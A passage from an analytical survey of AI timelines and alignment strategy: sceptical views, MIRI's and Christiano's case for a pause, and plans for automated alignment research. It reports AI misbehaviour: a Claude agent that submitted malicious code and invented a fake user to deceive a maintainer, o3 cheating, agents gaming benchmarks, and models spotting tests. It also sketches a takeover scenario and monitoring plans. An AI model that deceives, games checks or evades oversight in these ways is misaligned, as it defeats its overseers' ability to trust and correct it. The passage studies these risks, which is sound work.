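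Russell also illustrates how suddenly a missing idea can arrive. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a strong argument against waiting for experts to announce that a breakthrough is near, but it doesn't show that Szilard could have made reactors safe in 1933. Operators can control a reactor because a small fraction of the neutrons come out late, which slows the reaction enough for them to adjust it. Physicists discovered those neutrons in 1939, and the crucial safety work took place in the few years between the discovery of fission and the first reactor, which ran in 1942.

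According to AAAI's safety chapter, in about 2020 most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system with plain English instructions, such as to choose the answer most like what a peaceful and wise person would say. Few people could have prepared that method in 2015, although researchers already had the more general idea behind RLHF.

Russell's reply therefore supports starting early on general ideas and on training people who could act quickly once a design appeared. It doesn't show that this early work would be a large part of the whole job. If AGI is developed from today's models, the difficulty mostly disappears, because researchers already have something close to the design.

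### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the other sceptical view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect it to change society much as earlier major technologies such as electricity and the internet did. They expect its transformative effects to take decades, though they offer this as their median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

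One argument for slow change depends on separating several stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and organisations then have to decide to adopt the products, which have to spread through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in how people live. For example, AI might find promising drugs much faster than chemists do, but clinical trials would still take years.

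On this view, alignment is less urgent and less central than its advocates believe. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they expect controlling it to become a growing share of human work. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea, and they warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

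Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology is hard to test against new models. Some readers moved towards it when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that those readers might have misunderstood the thesis, which never depended on models being weak. By the same logic, an astonishing model would not refute it. Testing it requires measuring how quickly organisations change what they do, which takes years.

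In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, with Rishi Bommasani, announced a research organisation called STABL and revised their position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they put more emphasis than before on how capable AI will become and how much institutions will have to change. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who would use the obstacles to preserve existing professions and rules. For new drugs, they next want to ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient.

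The largest change concerns automated AI research. The 2025 essay rejected "fast takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's power. Kapoor and colleagues now say they take recursive self-improvement seriously, and plan to measure progress towards it to give the world early warning. They still doubt most forecasts of it. AI has improved rapidly at the tasks researchers usually test it on, where a computer can easily check the result, but they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the tests with better models.

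This concession matters because most of the bottlenecks they describe come after invention. A hospital may need a regulator's approval and new staff training before it can use an AI system, but an AI company can put its newest model to work on research immediately. Self-improvement could therefore go a long way before the rest of the economy had changed much, and this is where Lifland and colleagues think the great danger begins. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it. AI's weakness at open-ended research might, but that is a claim about capability, which a better model could overturn. Evidence from new models could therefore undermine the revised view more easily than the original.

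### Why they favour resilience

Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them. They think resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected and "must become central". One reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If criminals can obtain a capable model and remove its safeguards, aligning another company's model won't stop them.

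The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), for example, offers a way to assess how vulnerable a country is to the risks of advanced AI and how resilient it is, because tests of a model alone are a limited guide to the harm it will do. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is much more dangerous to a country whose hospitals take a year to install security updates than to one whose hospitals take a week. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that there are concrete plans for building and aligning AI systems but little discussion of how to prepare society to absorb them.

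Resilience appeals to people who are unsure about timelines because measures such as faster security updates are useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2080, and whatever its design. They are much less useful if an AI system takes power permanently, because resilience works best against harm from which a society can recover. Anyone who takes that outcome seriously still has a reason to work on alignment, which Kapoor and colleagues include among their defences. They advise shifting the balance of effort, whereas LeCun's objection would postpone work on human-level systems altogether.

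### Which sceptical predictions have held up

Several predictions about language models have proved wrong. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted, and that an agent can get it only by interacting with the world. In 2022, LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that no text explained this, so even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

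In 2023 he also argued that errors would build up as a model wrote. If each word has an independent chance e of sending the answer off course, an answer of n words has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of staying correct. With an error rate of 0.1% and an answer of 10,000 words, that is about one in 22,000. But models' errors are neither independent nor final. Models now reason at great length and still reach correct answers, because they can detect and correct earlier mistakes.

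LeCun now accepts that language models are good at mathematics, which he explains by saying that proofs are predictable sequences. This explanation is strained, because AI systems have proved results that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades. Kapoor and colleagues' distinction fits better, because a computer can check a proof.

Chollet's record is harder to judge. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on his original puzzles, where the company's earlier GPT-4o had scored about 5%. He accepted that o3 could adapt to new problems as earlier models could not, but denied that it was AGI. Whether his prediction held depends on whether the training that taught o3 to reason at length was one of the missing ideas or o3 is simply a better language model. The 76% in AAAI's survey is ambiguous in the same way, since respondents could disagree about whether such training is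 a new approach or a current one on a larger scale.

The claim that AI lacks a deeper understanding of physical reality has held up best. The Decoder described this lack in its account of the AAAI report, and LeCun could still cite robots and self-driving cars as evidence in October 2026. But according to AAAI's own chapter, there is no intrinsic obstacle to embodied agents that match human performance, and researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks. Weak physical understanding would delay HLMI, which includes manual work, more than it would delay an AI that does research on a computer.

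AI is also still weak at open-ended research, but the evidence comes from a few tests and could change with the next models. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in April 2025 that AI would take decades to transform society, and twenty months is too short a time to tell whether they are right.

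## The case that AGI is too near for alignment to be solved in time

Some of the people who take alignment most seriously expect dangerous systems within years and think alignment will take longer to solve. They conclude that companies must stop or slow development of their most capable models.

### Why MIRI turned from research to policy

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, had worked on alignment for longer than almost any other organisation. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over research, though it would continue some technical projects. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that it made the change because its leaders had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development "for a very long time".

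MIRI's leaders were pessimistic partly because they had concluded by 2020 that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed, and they did not think the rest of the field was moving fast enough either. Their hope came from events like the release of ChatGPT, which the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) credited with widening the range of ideas that policymakers would take seriously, so that they now discussed extinction risk more often and more sensibly. One reader concluded in a comment on the update that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down capabilities.

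Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's goal was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent disaster. By December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research together.

This position rests on the difficulty of alignment as well as on how soon AGI might arrive. In *The Problem*, an introduction to MIRI's views, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. MIRI's researchers also think alignment is extraordinarily hard. In an August 2026 debate, recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions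 "or their close neighbors". If he is right, twenty more years with the same institutions might not be enough.

### Only one chance

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that alignment is difficult largely because engineers can learn from failures only while AI systems are too weak to take over. In other fields, engineers can usually learn from a failure, as they did from the Comet crashes. If a company's alignment method fails on an AI system that could defeat humanity, nobody will get to try a better one.

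Being able to survive a failure and try again greatly improves the chance of success. Suppose that any serious method has a 60% chance of working, independently of the others. People who can survive their failures will almost certainly succeed within five attempts, because the chance that all five fail is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. People who cannot survive a failure have only a 60% chance, because they get one attempt.

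Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that researchers can learn from practising on weaker systems. But they argue that a weak system has no real opportunity to take over, so no test can show what it would do with one. Their book compares the situation to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for as long as they like, but they cannot bring it back for repairs after launch, and probes have failed in flight despite careful testing. The book argues that AI developers are worse off than those engineers because they train their systems without understanding in detail how the results work.

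Tests also become less informative if the system can recognise them. Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems can already tell when someone is testing them, and adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

How close this comes to a single attempt depends on how much the first dangerous system differs from the last safe one. Years of practice on safe systems will help a lot if the two are nearly the same, but may help very little if the dangerous system is far more capable or is the first to recognize that it could win.

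### Christiano's reasons for stopping now

Paul Christiano spent years working on prosaic alignment and rejected MIRI's confidence that it was impossible, so his shift towards supporting a pause is harder to attribute to a long-standing belief that the work was hopeless. In 2023 he told Patel that AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, had a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

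When Christiano joined the OpenAI board in September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November he told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. The coin-flip estimate is not directly comparable with the 15% from September, which allowed for the chance that companies or governments would slow down.

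Mowshowitz noted that Christiano might have described much the same dangers in 2016, except for how soon he expected them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings on how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

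One of Christiano's three main reasons for alarm is that recursive self-improvement may begin soon. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. If the feedback is strong enough, he expects companies to make more algorithmic progress in the following six months than in the years since the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

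The systems going through this process would probably not be aligned. Companies train their agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can, which could teach an agent to seek power and hide what it has done. Christiano used to consider this only a theoretical possibility, but he thinks recent incidents have shown that it is more than that. In one, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and then invented another user to persuade the maintainer to accept it (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano helped to invent RLHF, but he and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosted the lectures, called it a temporary measure because it rewards answers that people like and does not ensure that a system has the goals they intended.

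His remaining reason is poor security, which is why he wants companies to stop now instead of waiting until their models look dangerous. In the Patel interview, which was Constantin's source, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. If a company discovers next year that its newest model is out of control, and a rival country has already stolen its methods, the company can stop only by letting that country continue. In the lectures that Gibbs reported, Christiano called this one of the most likely routes to an extremely bad outcome and said that "we may already be in the regime where our brakes are not good enough."

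Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises how Christiano thinks a takeover might happen. A group of agents working inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the systems that run on the internet and finally overthrow the government. Better sandboxes and security would make the early steps harder, which is one reason he puts security first.

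The AI Futures Project reached a similar conclusion from its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they judge that companies are "not on track to align a SAR". On that timetable, companies have about a year to fix a problem that has already lasted longer than that. METR reported o3's deliberate cheating in mid-2025, and the Claude agent deceived the maintainer in July 2026. The models came from different companies, so the two incidents don't measure any one company's progress, but they suggest that neither company had a reliable solution.

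If a SAR is misaligned, it could pass its goals on to the systems it designs, or weaken the safety research its company asks it to do. Its work would also be hard to check, because by definition it is a better researcher than its overseers. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the recipe for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself. They want the whole industry to pause or slow down substantially, followed by an international agreement between governments.

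### What research would fill a pause

A pause only gives people time, so its value depends on how they use it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs. Developers must be able to make more capable systems safe, people must be able to judge how risky a system is, and someone must be able to hold development back when it is too risky. A pause uses the last ability, but it could also give people time to improve all three.

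Christiano would spend much of the time on building the ability to hold back. He thinks that fixing the companies' security would take months, possibly six to twelve. His pause would stop work on better algorithms and mean, as he put it in Toronto, "not training GPT-7", but people could keep using existing models. Alexander adds technology that would let each country check whether the others are keeping to a treaty. Little of this is alignment research, although alignment may depend on it.

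Alexander suggests using a decades-long global pause for research on alignment or on ways to make people more intelligent. The second suggestion responds to Yudkowsky's claim that today's institutions aren't up to the job. If today's researchers cannot solve the problem, better researchers would be more useful than more time.

Whether a pause makes an hour of alignment research more valuable depends on how late the work would otherwise be. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers needs ten more years to solve alignment, and AGI will arrive in two. The field will be eight years late, and one more researcher will make no difference. If a pause delays AGI by eight years, the field will finish just in time, and a small contribution could decide the outcome. If the pause lasts thirty years, the field will finish with more than twenty years to spare, and one more researcher will help it finish less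 than four days sooner.

Nobody knows how many years alignment research needs, so a pause raises its value most for someone who thinks the field will otherwise be late but could catch up during a pause of realistic length. This describes Christiano's position better than Yudkowsky's. Advocates of a pause still need alignment research, because without it the world would face the same danger when the pause ended.

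If companies paused the release of new models, researchers could finish experiments that now go out of date halfway through, and a finding about this year's models would still apply to the best models three years later. But researchers would be practising on models that were not yet dangerous, so the gap between those models and dangerous ones, which worries Yudkowsky and Soares, would remain. Alexander's fallback plan, to study systems on the brink of superintelligence, narrows that gap but is much riskier.

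Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes slowing development without stopping it, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Researchers would still get new models to learn from, and would have more time with each. The slowdown would help less if it still led to a dangerous system before anyone knew how to align one.

A pause also needs a condition for ending it. Christiano's condition is fairly concrete, since outside experts could test whether a company can keep intruders out. MIRI wants a halt until the world finds "some realistic path forward", which is much harder to recognise. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) knows of no better plan than not building superintelligence, and thinks AI companies are hoping a solution will turn up, perhaps with help from their AI systems.

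### Alignment might be easier than they think

Current models give some grounds for optimism. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says he thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what a typical person would want. In 2016, few people who worried about alignment would have expected to say that about any AI system.

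Hubinger is still very worried about future models. Good behaviour today is evidence that training can produce a helpful character, but much weaker evidence of how a system will behave when people cannot check its work. Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, and they disagreed about how much we can infer about later AI systems from the apparent niceness of current ones (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

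Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at several AI companies and at the UK institute, also rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of the difficulty. In the debate that gustaf transcribed, Irving strongly disagreed with the claim that the problem is beyond current institutions. Extreme confidence in either direction seems unwarranted when two experts who have thought about the problem for years can differ this much on the same evidence. But even a one in five chance that alignment fails would justify a pause with serious drawbacks if failure meant extinction and the pause was likely to help.

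### Learning from each model

A better answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI improves in steps. Companies release new models every few months, and each release gives researchers a chance to find faults before the next. The incident with the Claude agent did no harm and gave researchers a failure to examine. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But the newer models also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because they thought it was a test.

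Bensinger and colleagues doubt there will be many useful steps near human level. They point to Go, where AI had never won a match against even the weakest professionals and, within a year, never lost one against the best. Language models have improved more gradually. For several years they have been better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, which has given researchers time to study them.

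Automated research could end this period. If companies fit more than nine years of algorithmic progress into six months, as Christiano fears, progress will be at least eighteen times as fast. Researchers who now take six months to understand and fix a fault would have to do it in about ten days to have the fix ready at the same stage of development. Development would still happen in steps, but people would have no time to learn from them unless AI systems did most of the learning. Slower development would preserve this gradual process, so anyone who trusts it has a reason to support Amodei's proposal.

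### A pause might fail, or do harm

If the leading company stops, its rivals may continue. Research could move to less careful companies or to another country, and the leading company would lose its influence over how others behave. Alexander criticises people who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness but have no plan for what happens if the race continues. Christiano's narrower pause partly avoids this problem. If a company can't protect its new algorithms, they also help whoever steals them, so the company gives up less of its lead than it seems to by not developing them. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks a pause is reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agrees to one, though he admits few people share his view.

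Even an effective pause might be followed by a jump in AI capabilities. If factories kept making AI chips during the pause, companies could resume training with far more computing power than before. A jump would skip some of the small steps that researchers hope to learn from. A treaty that limited chips as well as training would reduce this risk but would be harder to negotiate and enforce.

Delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people whom AI could have saved would die during a ten-year pause. He still wants to slow down, because a catastrophe could kill far more. Some people fear that a pause would never end, but Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around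 me* (2026) that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as valuable as its supporters say.

### The danger of planning around 2027

Much of the urgency in the case for a pause now comes from forecasts that changed within weeks. Less than three months before their November update, Lifland and colleagues gave the speed-up they now infer from METR's report less than a 4% chance, even in their most aggressive forecast. They may have been right to change their minds, but forecasts that move this quickly could move back. Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

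Erdil puts the chance that AI more competent than any human expert will arrive before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Patel reports that they agreed the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case. In 2016, Karnofsky thought a 10% chance over a much longer period was enough to justify starting work.

Mowshowitz, who favours slowing down, warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the "baseline scenario". He thinks a SAR that year is somewhat less likely than not, and points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when a milestone arrives. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

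Some proposals for a pause meet both conditions better than others. Better security and ways to verify a treaty would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040. A campaign that tells the public to expect superintelligence next year may lose its credibility if it doesn't arrive, and researchers who abandon five-year projects may regret it if AGI turns out to be fifteen years away.

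## The case for having AI systems do most of the alignment research

If companies won't stop and human researchers can't finish in time, another possibility is to have AI systems do the research faster. On this view, people need to align only an AI system that is about as good at alignment research as they are, rather than a superintelligence. They would then run many copies of it and have the copies do most of the remaining work. Human research today would matter mainly if it helped people build such a system or check its work.

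### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted this plan in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems. OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It did not expect RLHF to be enough, because people won't be able to reliably judge the answers of a system much smarter than they are.

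The team planned to have AI systems help people judge difficult work, an approach known as scalable oversight. It would also study how models trained on tasks that people can judge would behave on tasks that people can't. To check the resulting AI researcher, the team would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would train some misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods detected them.

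The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Citing six people familiar with the work, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

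This tells us little about whether the plan could work, since OpenAI never tried it on the intended scale. But it does show a practical weakness, because a company that can automate alignment research can probably also automate research on more capable models, and both need the same chips. OpenAI still wants to automate research, though its published target is now broader. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

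### Hobbhahn's plan for 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, asked what a company should do if it fully expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow any safety plan that delayed it by no more than three months. His median forecast was that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company in 2027, and that companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers a year later. He thought companies needed a plan even if the chance of this was only a little above 10%. The date no longer looks extreme, since Lifland and colleagues also expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027.

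Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment before then, that AGI would have much the same design as existing models, and that governments would not agree on a treaty. Under those conditions, he thought a company had to do at least two things. First, it had to stop anyone from stealing its model and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere, because otherwise nobody could ensure that the alignment work was used. Second, it had to make sure that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, was not successfully scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of its own. The company could then use that AI to do a hundred years' worth of human safety research in less than a year.

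His most urgent measures were:

- Keep models reasoning in words that people can read and that reflect the real reasons for their actions, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use.
- Build monitors that check both the reasoning and the actions for signs of scheming.
- Develop ways to work safely with a model that might be scheming anyway.
- Find out when and why models scheme.
- Improve the tests that show whether all this is working.
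- Raise physical and computer security.

He gave lower priority to basic research on scalable oversight and on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He wanted both to continue, but thought it too risky to rely on them with only two or three years left.

Hobbhahn was most concerned that no company had published a plan detailed enough for outsiders to criticise. He thought nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors work, although they would be cheap, and that companies were far from having the safety culture they needed. He was also dissatisfied with his own list, which he compared to putting brakes on a car without considering seat belts or airbags. He wanted experiments to test whether different safeguards fail in the same situations, since two monitors that miss the same things are little better than one. A commenter added that the plan left out everything governments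 might do.

If all these measures worked, the company would have an automated researcher that wasn't plotting against it, but Hobbhahn says much less about how people would know whether its research was good.

### Which research people can check

Carlsmith's April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* discusses an "alignment MVP", or minimum viable product, a term he takes from Leike. This is AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that it can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also do it by building an alignment MVP first, and probably sooner. Building the MVP first might also work even if people couldn't build an aligned superintelligence unaided.

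The argument compares two approaches but doesn't show that either would work. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of taking over would also be capable of excellent alignment research, so someone will probably have a sufficiently capable system before it is too late. The difficulty is getting it to do good, honest work, which he thinks depends on how well people can judge the kind of research it is doing.

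| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a precise measurement improved | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether a model trained to write insecure code misbehaves in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Thought and argument alone | Working out how a future system might become dangerous |

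Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating anything that experiments or mathematics can check, because people have a good record of judging such work. Their record in philosophy and political argument is much worse. He therefore suggests automating experimental research first, then using a huge amount of it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. This plan requires people to build the first automated researchers without much new conceptual research, and he is only "cautiously optimistic" that they can.

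He also points out that people rarely judge research only by reading it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study its claims, but also consider the authors' reputation and who reviewed it. Researchers usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so the same paper might deserve less trust if an AI wrote it.

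### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

Leike is now at Anthropic, where he helped run one of the first substantial tests. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one, a problem Leike's old team had studied. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system smarter than they are.

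The score is the share of the gap between the two models that a method recovers. If w is the weak model's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and s is its accuracy when it learns from the weak model, the score is (s − w)/(c − w). For example, if w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 65%, the method recovers a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, which had far more working hours and could submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring system, but the difference is still very large.

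The results were weaker outside the original task. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics but only 0.47 on judging code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. The method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to have mislabeled each example, partly from the strong model's judgments, and corrects the labels accordingly. It improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance, because Sonnet 4's judgments gave too weak a signal to correct much. They suspect that a better way of eliciting those judgments might have helped.

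The agents also cheated. Some noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Others changed one answer at a time and resubmitted, using the change in score to work out the correct label. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries, but the researchers had not predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a larger experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small, openly available models. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods and tested them on three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score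 above zero. They rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at general tasks, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

The best methods closed from 26% (flattery) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also worked on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, although the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

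The last part of the experiment came closest to the plan OpenAI had announced, because a weaker model had to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The full figures are in an earlier version of the paper, which had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

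That result is less impressive than it sounds. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was aligning, and it could optimise directly for the automated audit that produced the final scores, whereas in the main experiment the audit was a separate test. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they warn that the ten faults cover only part of alignment.

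### Can people tell good AI research from bad?

Unlike these experiments, much of alignment research doesn't come with a score, and anyone who can't do the research may also be unable to tell when an AI has done it badly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the fullest version of this objection. It argues that automated research could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if none of the AIs doing it is scheming.

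They are most worried about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One such task is interpreting test results. Researchers can't safely test whether a new model would cause a catastrophe, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and then have to judge how much the result reveals about the risk of catastrophe.

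Another difficulty is combining evidence from many papers. Suppose reviewers initially think a new model is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each halve the odds that it is. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, even if every paper reported its results correctly.

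Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Some will be unlike human errors, such as an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, and they can produce papers faster than anyone can read them. The company might also discover a mistake only after releasing the model, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares raise.

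One reply is that checking is usually easier than producing. Mathematicians can often follow proofs they could never have found. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing such methods would have. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment by themselves must also think that people can recognise a solution. At first, the automated researchers would only have to match the best human experts, so nobody would yet have to judge superhuman work.

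This argument is persuasive where a score or a proof can mostly settle whether the work is good, but less so where people have to decide whether the score measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues found that agents that worked on only one benchmark produced methods that did not carry over to others, which the researchers could tell only because they had other benchmarks for comparison. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing human work is good, as Carlsmith acknowledges, which suggests they may struggle to judge an AI's work too.

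AI systems could help with the checking, for instance by debating a paper's merits or by breaking a large question into smaller ones. Carlsmith doubts that this can always make up for a lack of expertise. A large team with no training in physics would probably struggle to judge new work in string theory, however many debates they heard. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will need difficult judgments, and that existing methods don't provide a way to recombine answers that depend on one another. Agents are also not yet reliable checkers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that they could not adequately locate reward hacks on a benchmark designed to test this.

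A more promising reply is to measure how well people can check an AI's work, using questions that already have answers. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would try to reproduce those results with the model's help, which could show which methods of oversight lead people to the right answers. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in good papers and count how many the reviewers catch. They could train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones they can still mark, to learn how it behaves on work that nobody can judge.

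Such tests could usefully show that a method of checking is bad, but they can't fully show that it is good enough, because they cover only questions that people have already answered and mistakes that somebody thought to plant. A scheming model might also do honest work whenever it suspected that the answer was already known. Bowkis and colleagues still recommend these tests, because without them a company would rely on reviewers whose error rate nobody had measured.

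Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies having a commercial reason to learn how to check AI work that is hard to score. They want AI to do biology and plan businesses, where good work is hard to score, as it is in alignment research. But they might learn too late, after AI has already transformed AI research, and a mistake in a business plan does much less harm than a mistake about whether a superintelligence is safe.

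### What people should do first

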